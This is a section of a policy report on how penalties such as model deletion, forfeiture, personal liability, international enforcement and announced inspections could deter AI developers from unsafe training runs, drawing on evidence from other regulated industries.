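Deletion aims at the gain itself. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required several companies to delete models or algorithms built on improperly obtained data:

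- In 2019, it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had collected Facebook users' data through a deceptive quiz, to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from them. The company was already bankrupt.
- In 2021, it reached a settlement with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, over allegations that the company had misled users about facial recognition and kept photos from deactivated accounts. Everalbum had to delete the facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos.
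- In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy algorithms built on data that its app had allegedly collected from children without their parents' consent.
- In 2023, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete facial recognition models built on customers' images, and to stop using the technology for surveillance for five years.

These cases show that an American regulator can get a company to delete a model, but they are a partial precedent for unsafe training runs. None involved a model that had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Everalbum, WW and Rite Aid settled, so no court had to decide whether the FTC could force a company that fought the case to delete its model.

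The connection between the breach and the model was also unusually close. A company that trains a model on data it had no right to use would not have that model if it had obeyed the law. A developer that skips a safety test might have built the same model even if it had run the test, and could argue that a court should order the test rather than deletion. Deletion is easier to justify if the law prohibited the training run itself, or if the model turns out to be too dangerous to keep.

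Copies are the main practical problem. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes, which fits on one large drive. An inspector can watch a company erase its known copies but cannot prove that there are no others. Scher and colleagues concede that people will keep using models whose parameters are already public, and their draft would limit only large modifications to them.

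The developer also keeps the code, the data and the knowledge of what worked, so it can train a replacement more cheaply. It may have trained a second model on the first one's outputs. An effective order has to forbid retraining for some time and cover derived models, as the FTC's orders covered algorithms derived from the data.

According to MeriTalk, Sanders and Casar's bill would have a new agency supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from advanced systems and oversee the destruction of superintelligent ones. Removal would be less drastic because it would preserve the rest of the developer's investment, but the agency would have to establish that the capabilities were gone rather than hidden.

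### Taking money and equipment

Under forfeiture, the state takes assets connected with a violation. Taking profits removes the developer's gain, while taking chips also leaves it with less compute for later work. A court may be able to freeze the assets during the case so the developer cannot sell or move them.

A developer that commits a violation may have rented its chips or borrowed money against them, and innocent owners and lenders will object to confiscation. Chips also lose value quickly, so chips that were scarce at the time of the violation may be common by the end of a long case.

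A developer that forfeits chips because of a violation receives no compensation, which makes the loss a penalty. The Constitution would require the US government to pay owners if it instead took their chips as part of a general programme to bring chips under state control. Scher and colleagues suggest that the government could do this through eminent domain, its power to take private property for public purposes, and move the chips into monitored facilities.

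### Bans and prison for individuals

A company's shareholders bear the cost of its fines, even though a manager or engineer made the decision that led to them. Personal penalties are imposed directly on that person. The company may reimburse a manager's fine or buy insurance against it, but nobody else can serve the manager's prison sentence.

Bans on individuals could also incapacitate a project, because few people have the necessary skills. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. They cite the head of Amazon's AI research lab, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large computing budget. Banning a few dozen of these people could delay a project more than a large fine would. However, banned researchers may move abroad or advise the company informally,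 and each person would matter less if AI systems did more of the research.

The draft agreement would track the employment of people who had worked on restricted research and have American and Chinese officials interview them. It also treats well-paid lawful work as a complement to penalties. The precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, established in 1994, which gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so they would not help other countries build nuclear weapons.

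Prison terms require the strongest proof, because a prosecutor usually has to show beyond reasonable doubt what a particular person did and knew. This is difficult when hundreds of people contribute to a training run, and senior managers can make it harder by leaving risky decisions to subordinates and avoiding written warnings. A law can counter this by requiring a named executive to certify that the company has met its duties, because a false certificate is easier to attribute to one person than a collective failure is.

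Some evidence from outside AI suggests that personal liability changes managers' conduct. In a 2021 article in the *Journal of Finance*, Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran studied New England banks between 1867 and 1880. New laws had protected the property of newly married women from their husbands' creditors, so bankers who married after the change had less to lose if their bank failed. Their banks borrowed more, were more likely to break lending rules and lost more capital in the depression of the 1870s. The comparison is informative because a banker's marriage date affected his own liability but not the bank's.

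In a 1996 study, the criminologists Raymond Paternoster and Sally Simpson gave business students and managers descriptions of corporate offences such as price-fixing and asked whether they would commit them. The threat of sanctions made people with weak moral objections less willing to commit the offences. It made little difference to those who considered the conduct seriously wrong, since they did not intend to offend anyway.

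The banking study concerns the loss of family wealth, and the other measures what people say they would do, so neither shows how much a prison term would deter an AI executive. Together they make it plausible that managers take fewer risks when they bear some of the consequences. This may not apply to an AI executive who thinks a rival's model would be more dangerous than their own, since they might regard breaking the rule as the responsible choice.

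Harsh personal penalties can also discourage people from reporting problems. An engineer who discovers that a run has crossed a threshold may stay silent if the report could be used to prosecute them. Scher and colleagues propose that each country set up secure channels for reporting accidental discoveries of restricted methods. These channels would work better if the law promised leniency to people who reported promptly.

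### Destroying the company

Opponents of dissolving companies as a penalty usually cite the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron. In March 2002, US prosecutors charged the firm with obstruction of justice because its staff had destroyed Enron documents. Clients left, a jury convicted the firm in June, and it stopped auditing public companies at the end of August. The court later fined it only $500,000. Most of its roughly 28,000 American employees had done no work for Enron. In 2005, the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the judge had instructed the jury wrongly, but by then the firm had no business left.

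Critics say such sanctions harm innocent people and cannot be reversed after a mistake. Prosecutors who share these concerns may avoid charging large companies at all, which makes the threat less believable.

Andersen's collapse may have been unusual. The legal scholar Gabriel Markoff examined publicly traded companies convicted of federal crimes between 2001 and 2010 and found none that had failed because of its conviction. Prosecutors may have spared the companies most likely to collapse, so this result does not show that companies can always survive a conviction. An auditor is especially vulnerable because its business depends on trust and it cannot audit public companies without official permission. An AI developer might keep its customers as long as its model worked.

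Dissolving the company may not end the dangerous activity, because someone else could buy the chips and the model and hire the staff, perhaps within months. To stop the project, the court would have to decide what happens to the chips, model and staff, which it could also do without dissolving the company. Dissolution adds a severe threat against owners, but a government may be reluctant to carry it out if it depends on the developer for defence or fears losing ground to another country.

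### Developers in other countries

A fine does little to deter a foreign company with no assets that a court can seize. The government can still deny the company chips or bar it from the country's market. A market ban hurts a company in proportion to its sales there, so it may not deter a developer that mainly serves customers at home or works for its own government.

Denying chips can affect developers that sell nothing abroad. Belfield notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each of the nuclear-related goods under comparable export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He proposes allowing countries to import the most advanced chips only if an international agency has certified their AI regulation.

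Such a rule would punish every developer in an uncertified country, including careful ones. They might press their government for better regulation to get the country certified, but no developer could regain access through its own good conduct. A permanent embargo on a country would deter even less, because nobody there could avoid it by complying. It may still slow dangerous work by limiting the supply of chips, until smuggling or domestic production makes up for the loss.

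When the violator is a state, no court can force it to pay or imprison its leaders while they remain in power, so other states have to respond, and they need to agree on what counts as a violation. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody restrained other countries, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

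### Penalties in a draft international agreement

Scher and colleagues' draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²². It would also limit further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP. Each country would have to penalise people and organisations within its borders that conducted prohibited research, in proportion to the violation and heavily enough to deter it. The draft sets no fine amounts or prison terms. Its commentary says penalties may need to be severe and suggests countries could explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

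Under the draft, anyone who develops AI above the limits without authorisation is also assumed to be trying to create superintelligence, so a state could not defend an illegal run by claiming that it only wanted a better translation system.

If one country suspects another of a violation, the accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. An executive council, at first consisting only of the United States and China, can order a short-notice inspection, and the accused country must admit inspectors within 24 hours. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring or the surrender of AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks on AI projects, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres.

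Except in emergencies, countries would have to try milder measures first, such as trade restrictions, asset restrictions and visa bans. A country that took a Protective Action would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop. It could not use the action to annex territory or change a government. Other members would agree not to retaliate against a measured action.

The council's decisions require consensus, so either the United States or China could block an inspection or a finding against itself. The draft would still let a member with credible evidence act alone, and the council would review the action afterwards. The agreement could therefore work somewhat like a court against a smaller country, with the United States and China as judges, but enforcing it against either of them would depend on the other's willingness to risk a conflict.

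A country could withdraw from the agreement after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips, and it would remain subject to Protective Actions. A government withdrawing to build superintelligence would have little reason to cooperate. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite United Nations sanctions.

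They mention technical ways to make withdrawal harder, though the draft does not require them. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips. New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working, or countries could place important data centres in a third country. These measures would incapacitate a violator without an attack, but governments would have to accept them in advance, and a switch that an enemy or a hacker could misuse would be a serious security risk.

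### Threats to sabotage a rival's project

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that great powers may deter each other without a treaty, through what they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). A state that feared a rival's AI project would threaten to disable it, first through covert sabotage and then, if necessary, through open cyberattacks and physical strikes. The last steps could include attacks on targets unrelated to AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that the threat alone might lead states to police their own developers and avoid provocative projects.

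MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the proposal against conditions from research on military deterrence. The threatening state needs a clear line that it can monitor and that its rival must cross to reach its goal. The rival must believe the threat and expect to lose more than it would gain by crossing the line. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as one such line. MIRI objects that automation advances gradually, so a country could take many small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. If automated research then speeds up progress, there may be little time to respond.

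MIRI also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. A developer can restart a corrupted training run from an earlier checkpoint. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. Deterring a state that expects superintelligence to bring world dominance would probably require threatening more than its AI facilities. This would replace deterrence by denial, which persuades a rival that its project will fail, with deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm that would outweigh the gains from success. MIRI considers punishment more likely to escalate, and would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres.

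Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* replies to some of these objections. A vague limit can still deter. Russia, for example, does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down an aircraft, and is probably more cautious as a result. A state can also make its limits clear by starting with small attacks. Delaney still doubts that the threat would succeed. Assuming the United States leads in AI, he gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would attack effectively enough to delay American development by at least six months, and if it did, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. By these personal estimates, each step is more likely than not, but the chance of all three is only about 25 percent.

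*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if large AI projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only missile threats would remain, which would be highly unstable. Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM might therefore avoid the highest level of cybersecurity and place data centres far from cities. Weaker security would also make it easier for criminals or other states to steal a dangerous model.

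People also disagree about whether such threats are legitimate. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* reports that Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". It replies that sabotage would be self-defence, since an attempt to dominate others through superintelligence could count as an act of war. This argument depends on knowing the rival's purpose, which may be hard to infer from a training run that could also have commercial uses.

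Other researchers would reduce the incentive to attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry more resilient so that conflict becomes less attractive. A state that could recover from an attack would have less to fear from a rival, but it would also be harder to stop if it were building a dangerous system.

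### Economic sanctions as threats and as punishments

Economic sanctions are less likely than sabotage to start a war, and they have a long record of use. Gary Hufbauer and colleagues, in the third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, judged about a third of the 204 episodes they studied to be at least partly successful. The rate was about half when the sanctioning country wanted only a modest policy change. The political scientist Robert Pape examined the 40 successes claimed in an earlier edition and accepted only five, mainly because force or other causes could explain the rest.

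Both counts leave out many cases in which the target gave in before anyone imposed sanctions. Daniel Drezner's 2003 article *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* found that many disputes ended at the threat stage, and that threats led to larger concessions than sanctions already in force. A government that expects sanctions to hurt more than conceding has good reason to yield early. Governments that let sanctions begin are more likely to have already decided to bear them, so the poor record of imposed sanctions understates what threats can achieve.

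The disputes behind these findings mostly concerned trade, labour rights and other ordinary policies. A government that believed superintelligence would decide its survival would probably accept much greater losses before giving way, as North Korea has done for its nuclear weapons. Threats of economic sanctions are more likely to work against a country that sees advanced AI mainly as a source of growth and needs foreign chips and markets to profit from it.

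## What announcing a penalty in advance changes

An announced penalty, like a threat of economic sanctions, works best if nobody has to impose it. To be deterred, a developer has to know about the penalty and believe the regulator would impose it. Publishing the penalty can backfire by showing a developer the most it could lose or by giving it a deadline to beat. Almost all the evidence on these effects comes from drivers, parents, people on probation and older industries such as paper-making.

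### Notice

A penalty can deter only people who know about it. Large developers employ lawyers to follow legislation, so they probably know that a fine exists, but an engineer who decides whether to skip a test may never have read the law.

For criminal penalties, notice is a legal requirement. The US Constitution forbids Congress and the states to punish acts that were not crimes when people committed them, or to increase the punishment afterwards. The European Convention on Human Rights has a similar rule. A legislature that wants to imprison people for an unsafe run therefore has to pass the law before the run.

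Civil penalties are less strictly limited. American courts generally assume that a new civil law applies only to later conduct, but a legislature can make it cover earlier conduct too. Superfund, a 1980 law on toxic waste sites, has made companies pay to clean up waste they dumped before the law existed. A retroactive penalty cannot change what a developer has already done, though the prospect of one might make developers more careful about conduct that is still legal.

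There is some evidence that announcing a higher penalty changes what companies do. A study by Sarah Stafford, cited in Shimshack and Ward's *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), found fewer hazardous waste violations after the maximum penalty rose. The study compared violations before and after the change but had no data on enforcement, so it can't rule out that regulators became stricter at the same time.

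### Threats a regulator would rather not carry out

Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a threat is hard to believe if carrying it out would also hurt whoever made it. One remedy is to give up the freedom to back down. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott found the same problem in government policy in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government that wants to keep houses off a flood plain says it will not build dams to protect them. People build there anyway because they expect the government to build the dams once the houses are there.

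A regulator may be in the same position once a model has been trained. Suppose a law threatens to delete any model whose developer broke a safety rule during training. The developer would earn $1.5 billion from the model by obeying the rule and $2 billion by breaking it, and the regulator would have a 30 percent chance of discovering a violation. If the regulator always deleted the model after discovering a violation, breaking the rule would earn the developer $1.4 billion on average, so the developer would obey.

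Now suppose the developer breaks the rule and the regulator finds out. By then the model is worth $4 billion to the developer and its customers together, and late safety tests put the expected harm from keeping it at $1 billion. Deleting it would therefore cost society a net $3 billion, while a $200 million fine would cost society almost nothing, because the money only changes hands. A regulator that considers only this case will choose the fine. If the developer foresees this, it expects $1.94 billion from breaking the rule and goes ahead. It would be deterred only if it believed the regulator was at least 81 percent likely to delete the model after discovering the violation.

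The most severe sanctions are often the least believable. A regulator loses little by imposing a fine, unless the fine would bankrupt the company, but deleting a model destroys something people already use.

A regulator also has to protect its reputation, because if it spares one developer, the others will conclude that it won't carry out its threat to delete models. This is a strong reason to be firm in an industry with thousands of companies, where sacrificing one valuable product can influence many later decisions. It is a weaker reason when only a handful of developers can train the most advanced models, because each deletion sacrifices more and fewer companies learn from it.

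### Ways to bind the regulator

A minimum penalty prevents the regulator from settling for a token fine. The AI Act and the three state laws set only maximums, whereas Hawley and Blumenthal's bill sets a minimum of $1 million a day. Even with a minimum, the regulator can decide not to bring a case, and it is more likely to do so if even the minimum seems too harsh. To deter the developer in this example, the minimum would also have to be about $1.67 billion, which would be absurd for a late report. A legislature could limit the minimum to serious violations and require the regulator to publish its reasons for dropping a case.

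Another approach is to give the decision to someone with less to lose from punishing the developer. Governments have made central banks independent partly because of Kydland and Prescott's argument. A politician who has promised low inflation may still be tempted to cut interest rates before an election. The attorneys general who enforce the state AI laws are also elected, and many of California's voters work in the technology industry. The European Commission enforces the AI Act but is also responsible for Europe's economic growth. A more independent body would find it easier to carry out a threat when doing so is unpopular or hurts the economy. But it might punish harmless violations too heavily, and the legislature could still overrule it by changing the law.

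A bond requires the developer to act, by depositing money before training and showing that it has met its duties to get the money back. If the developer breaks the rules, the regulator keeps the money and does not have to collect a fine from a company that may have spent its cash on chips. This penalty also leaves the model in use, which removes the regulator's main reason for leniency.

American coal companies have had to post bonds since the late 1970s to guarantee that they will restore the land they mine. Some states let large companies guarantee their own bonds, and several of those companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. A bond therefore has to be cash or a guarantee from someone else, such as an insurer.

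The main drawback of a bond is its cost to developers that obey the law. If a developer could earn 15 percent a year on its money and the deposit paid 5 percent, a $1.67 billion bond would cost it $167 million a year. A large company could afford this, but many start-ups could not. A bond also does nothing about undeclared runs, since a developer hiding a run will not pay a deposit on it. For declared runs, a bond is probably the strongest of the three remedies, provided an independent body decides whether the developer gets its money back.

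### Announcing the penalty or the inspection

A regulator can publish the penalty without publishing when and where it will inspect. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, used speeding to study a similar choice in schools, which can tell pupils exactly what a test will cover or withhold that information.

Suppose the police can watch 20 kilometres of a 100-kilometre road, and a driver gains $30 from speeding over each kilometre. If the fine is $100 and the police keep their positions secret, the expected fine is $20 per kilometre, so drivers speed everywhere. If the police announce their positions, drivers slow down on those 20 kilometres. With a $200 fine, secrecy works better because the expected fine is $40 per kilometre, so drivers slow down on the whole road. Announcing positions would let them speed on the other 80 kilometres. Announcing inspections therefore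 makes sense when the penalty is too small, or inspectors too few, to deter everyone at once.

*A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) tested this reasoning on highways in the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders, where the police announced some of their radar controls. They named a 30 to 40 kilometre section of road and a six-hour period, but not the radar's exact position or the direction of traffic it would face. On the A10 highway, drivers had about a 20 percent chance of passing a working radar during an announced control and less than a 1 percent chance otherwise. On the A14, the chances were 24 and 1.7 percent.

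Eeckhout and colleagues estimated that an announcement reduced the proportion of vehicles speeding by 5 to 16 percent on the A10, 8 to 10 percent on the A14, and only 2 to 4 percent on a third, shorter highway. These estimates account for traffic, the calendar and other conditions. The effects are modest for such a large increase in the chance of detection, perhaps because some drivers never heard the announcements.

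The theory assumes that offenders cannot easily move out of the watched group. Belgian drivers who wanted to avoid the radar would have had to take slow country roads or travel hours earlier or later. A developer cannot easily move a training run that is under way, but it can choose a different data centre before the run starts. If it knows the inspection date, it can also correct its records or delete evidence.

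An inspection can lose its effect as soon as it is over if companies know that another is unlikely to follow soon. *Do Safety Inspections Improve Safety?* (Liang, 2023) found that American trucks had sharply more accidents immediately after a roadside inspection, adding up to 1,803 extra accidents a year. Liang attributes these accidents to drivers speeding and maintaining their trucks less well just after being inspected.

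Evidence from paper mills is more reassuring. Shimshack and Ward explain that environmental inspectors had to discuss their plans with a mill's managers beforehand and could not choose mills purely at random, but the mills' reported compliance hardly differed between months with and without an inspector present. This comparison could have missed a mill that cleaned up just for the visit, but it suggests that predictable inspections do not always lead to cheating.

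An AI regulator would usually do better to publish the penalties and duties but not the inspection dates. Routine document audits are the exception, because advance notice gives an honest developer time to collect the documents. Announcing which developer the regulator will sanction first is a separate strategy, because it singles out a company rather than a place or time.

Leaving the rule itself uncertain might also reduce harm. In *Speed limits*, Jelnov and Klunover (2021) model a regulator that fines people whose harmful activity exceeds a certain level, but doesn't know how much each person gains from it. They find that random punishment can sometimes minimise harm. In AI, an uncertain compute threshold would make it harder for developers to design runs just below it. But a careful developer would not know whether the law applied to its run, and courts are unlikely to let a government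 punish someone for exceeding a threshold it kept secret.

### When a fine becomes a price

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) describes an experiment in which a fine for collecting children late from day care led more parents to do so. The experiment covered ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. When parents were late, a teacher had to stay behind. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child collected at least ten minutes late. The monthly fee was 1,400 shekels. The six centres removed the fine at the start of week 17.

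| Average late arrivals per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 (no fine) | Weeks 5–16 (fine) | Weeks 17–20 (fine removed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that introduced the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres that never had it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations. The first is that the fine changed how parents saw the teachers' extra time, from a favour they felt they should not abuse to a service they could buy. The second is that the fine gave parents information. The contract did not specify what would happen if they came late, so they may have worried that the centre would eventually exclude their child. The fine suggested that they would face nothing worse than a small charge, and removing it did not bring the worry back. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right, and Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have reduced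 lateness.

In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the legal scholar Robert Cooter defined a price as what someone pays to do something allowed, and a sanction as what the law imposes for doing something forbidden. He argued that officials should set a price if they can measure the harm but do not know how people ought to behave, and a sanction if they know the right behaviour but cannot measure the harm. By Cooter's reasoning, the lack of a reliable figure for the harm from unsafe training runs favours sanctions, but officials would also need to know how much caution is enough, and experts disagree about that.

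A large developer may treat a small fine as a price, even if the law calls it a sanction. A company that can save $20 million by skipping tests could simply budget for a possible $1 million fine. The moral explanation for the parents' behaviour applies less directly to a company, which does not feel guilty about imposing on someone. Its employees might, though, and a fixed charge could make them less willing to object.

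The explanation based on information applies better to AI developers, but only if the announced maximum is the worst that can happen. A developer that breaks California's law could also face lawsuits, lose customers or provoke stricter legislation, and its lawyers will know this. A $1 million maximum is therefore less reassuring to a developer than the 10-shekel fine was to parents.

Fines on companies often reduce violations, as Shimshack and Ward found for American paper mills. The mills already knew that they could be fined, and a fine on one of them showed the others that the regulator was stricter than they had thought. The day-care parents, by contrast, learned from their fine that the consequences were milder than they had feared. So whether a penalty encourages or discourages violations may depend on what the company expected before it learned of the penalty.

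A legislature can make a fine less like a price by raising it for repeated violations, as New York does, and by requiring the developer to correct the violation after paying.

### Starting before the deadline

Legislatures usually leave some time between passing a law and bringing it into force. Developers may need this time to hire evaluators, secure their servers and write a safety framework. The delay also gives them a reason to train or release a model before the rules apply.

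Companies in other industries have rushed in this way. The United States announced stricter emission limits for new heavy diesel engines years before they applied in 2007. Katherine Rittenhouse and Matthew Zaragoza-Watkins found in 2018 that truck sales rose just before the limits took effect and fell afterwards, as buyers bought older models early. Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael found in 2003 that North Carolina landowners close to colonies of an endangered woodpecker also cut their trees sooner, apparently to keep the birds from settling there and bringing restrictions on logging.

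Such a rush does not always happen. In 1990, Congress passed limits, effective from 1995, on sulphur dioxide from power plants. Mining companies had a reason to sell more high-sulphur coal before then. Corrado Di Maria, Ian Lange and Edwin van der Werf found in 2014 that coal prices fell, but power plants did not burn significantly more high-sulphur coal. They concluded that market conditions and other regulations had prevented a rush.

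How much a developer gains from an early start depends on what the law exempts. The truck buyers could keep using their old engines for years. The AI Act offered a smaller advantage by giving developers two more years to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. New York's disclosure rule covers operating a model as well as developing it, so a developer would not avoid it by training earlier.

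Starting early also means training with less computing power. If a developer's computing power doubles every six months, a run started six months earlier has half as much. A developer is most likely to rush when it already has enough chips and can finish a leading run, which takes two to four months, well before the deadline. Rushing could be dangerous, because the developer might skip tests it would otherwise have done.

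Legislators can reduce the incentive by applying the rules to any run still in progress when the law takes effect, and to the later use of models trained before then. This would not punish developers retroactively as long as the penalties covered only what they did after that date. Legislators can also set different deadlines for different duties, since a developer can notify a regulator within days but may need a year to prepare for an independent audit.

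### What makes a threat believable

Companies judge a regulator largely by what it has done before. Shimshack and Ward studied 217 large American pulp and paper mills between 1988 and 1996. An additional fine on one mill reduced the probability of a violation across the state by about 64 percent in the following year and 27 percent in the year after. The other mills in the state responded almost as strongly as the one that was fined. In an average month, slightly more than 2 percent of mills broke their discharge limits, so a 64 percent reduction would bring the rate below 1 percent.

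The size of the fine had less influence. A fine 10 percent larger reduced violations by only about 1 percent more. Formal warnings and orders without a fine had no detectable effect. The mills reported their own discharges, so some of the improvement could have been false reporting, but employees could go to prison for falsifying a report. A later study by Shimshack and Ward, *Enforcement and over-compliance*, found that many mills already within their limits reduced their discharges further when regulators fined other mills.

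These results suggest that a new AI regulator could gain more from imposing a moderate fine early than from announcing a higher maximum. The effect might be smaller in AI, because paper mills had much less to gain from a violation than a developer in a race does. The decline in the second year implies that the regulator would have to keep enforcing the law.

Publicity can make a single penalty more effective. In 2009, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began sending press releases to local newspapers about workplaces with fines of more than $40,000. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this cutoff to measure the effect of the press releases, since workplaces just above and just below it are probably similar in other ways. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy reports that a press release led to 73 percent fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry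 within 5 kilometres. OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to get the same improvement.

Fear of a fine does not seem to be the main reason compliance improved. According to the American Economic Association, compliance improved where trade unions were strong but not where they were weak. Johnson concludes that employers wanted to avoid costly reactions from their workers. Publicity may also increase the chance of detection. *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) found that whistleblower tips rose by about 15 percent at nearby workplaces in the same industry after a press release, and by more if the release mentioned OSHA's whistleblowing programme.

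Few AI researchers belong to unions, but the most sought-after ones can threaten to leave, and business customers can choose another supplier. The industry is so small that every leading developer would hear about a penalty within hours, even without a press release from the regulator. The main value of publicity might therefore be in telling employees how to report violations.

Hawaii's HOPE probation programme tested whether a clear warning followed by quick and certain punishment would change behaviour. A judge told people on probation, many of them drug users, that every violation would lead to a short jail stay. *Managing Drug Involved Probationers With Swift and Certain Sanctions* (Hawken and Kleiman, 2009) reports a randomised trial in which participants failed far fewer drug tests, missed fewer appointments and were less likely to be arrested than people on ordinary probation. Courts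 also sentenced participants to an average of 138 days of incarceration, compared with 267 for those on ordinary probation, according to the National Institute of Justice.

A larger trial with 1,504 people in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas did not reproduce the main benefits. The National Institute of Justice's *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage* (2018) reports that police rearrested 40 percent of HOPE participants and 44 percent of those on ordinary probation, a difference that was not significant. Courts convicted 28 percent of HOPE participants and 26 percent of the comparison group of a new offence. The final report, *Evaluation of the Honest Opportunity Probation With Enforcement Demonstration Field Experiment* (2018), rated implementation good to excellent, so poor implementation does not explain the result. The researchers stressed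 that results may depend on how well ordinary probation already works locally.

HOPE participants in the larger trial complied better with some of the conditions that officers could easily check. Thirty percent missed a visit to their probation officer, compared with 44 percent of the comparison group, and 11 percent failed to pay their fees and fines, compared with 18 percent. If developers responded in the same way, a quick and certain penalty would make them file their reports on time without necessarily making their training runs safer.

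## Deterring several developers with limited enforcement capacity

A regulator with enough staff for one major case at a time can credibly threaten a single developer. The same threat may fail against five, because each can expect the regulator to be busy with one of the others. The regulator can deter more violations with the same staff by announcing whom it will pursue first, watching past violators more closely, or reducing penalties for developers that report themselves. The evidence for these methods comes from tax collection, policing and pollution control, while the work on AI consists of mathematical models.

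### How violators protect each other

Suppose five developers would each gain $100 million by breaking a rule. The fine is $300 million and everyone can see who has broken the rule, but the regulator can fine only one developer. If several break the rule, the regulator picks one at random.

| Developers that violate | Chance of a fine for each | Expected fine | Net result of violating |
|---|---|---|---|
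| 1 | 100% | 3.0 | −2.0 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 33% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 25% | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| 5 | 20% | 0.6 | +0.4 |

If all five developers violate the rule, each expects to gain 1 and lose 0.6, so none has a reason to stop. If all five obey, a developer that broke the rule alone would certainly lose 3, so they all keep obeying. Both situations are stable, and the same developers under the same law could end up in either. A developer will violate the rule if it expects three others to do so, but will obey if it expects only one other to violate.

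Kleiman and Kilmer (2009), in *The dynamics of deterrence*, studied this kind of tipping between high and low rates of violation. They found that making punishment more likely for each violation can reduce total punishment, provided that offenders respond to the threat. In the example, if the regulator could fine two developers instead of one, each of five violators would expect to lose 1.2, so each would do better by obeying. The regulator would then impose no fines, down from one.

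The extra capacity may not have to be permanent. Kleiman (2009), in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*, points out that a temporary increase can have a lasting effect if it gets the whole group to obey. Once all five developers obey, the capacity to fine one of them is enough to keep them all obeying.

A legislature could also solve the problem by raising the fine above 5, since a one-in-five chance of paying it would then outweigh the gain. But the fine would have to grow with the number of developers, and very large fines may be uncollectable or hard to believe, for the reasons given in earlier sections.

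### Announcing an order of priority

The regulator can get the same result with a fine of 3 and no extra staff. Call the developers A, B, C, D and E, and suppose the regulator announces that if several of them violate, it will fine the one that comes first in the alphabet. A would then face a certain fine of 3 for a gain of 1, whatever the others do, so A obeys. B can predict this and knows it would be the first violator on the list, so B obeys too. The same reasoning applies to C, D and E, so all five obey and the regulator fines nobody.

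Kleiman explains the idea with two people, Al and Bob. Obeying a rule costs each of them $10, and the penalty for breaking it is $15. The authorities can punish only one of them. Without an order of priority, both break the rule and one pays the penalty. If the authorities announce that they will punish Al first, both obey.

Chassang, Del Carpio and Kapon (2022), in *Using Divide and Conquer to Improve Tax Collection*, prove the general result for a government that can collect by force from only some of the people who owe it money. If it picks its targets at random, there are two stable outcomes: everyone pays or nobody does. If everyone knows in advance the order in which it will pursue people, the only stable outcome is that everyone pays.

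### What the order depends on

Even with an order of priority, the expected penalty has to exceed the gain from violating, which in the example requires a detection probability above one-third. At 30 percent, A expects to lose only 0.9 for a gain of 1, so A violates, and so do the others.

The order also relies on A's obedience leaving the regulator free to deal with B. This holds when violations are visible, because the regulator spends almost no time on a developer that has filed its report, but not when the regulator has to inspect a developer to find out whether it obeyed, since the inspection takes about as long either way. Suppose the regulator can inspect one developer a year. If it chooses at random, each expects to lose 0.6 and all five violate. If it announces that it will inspect A, then A obeys, but the other four know they won't be inspected, so they violate. This is still better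 than choosing at random, but it deters one developer instead of five.

An announced order therefore works best against breaches that anyone can see, such as a missing safety framework or an overdue audit. It is much less useful against skipped tests and undeclared runs.

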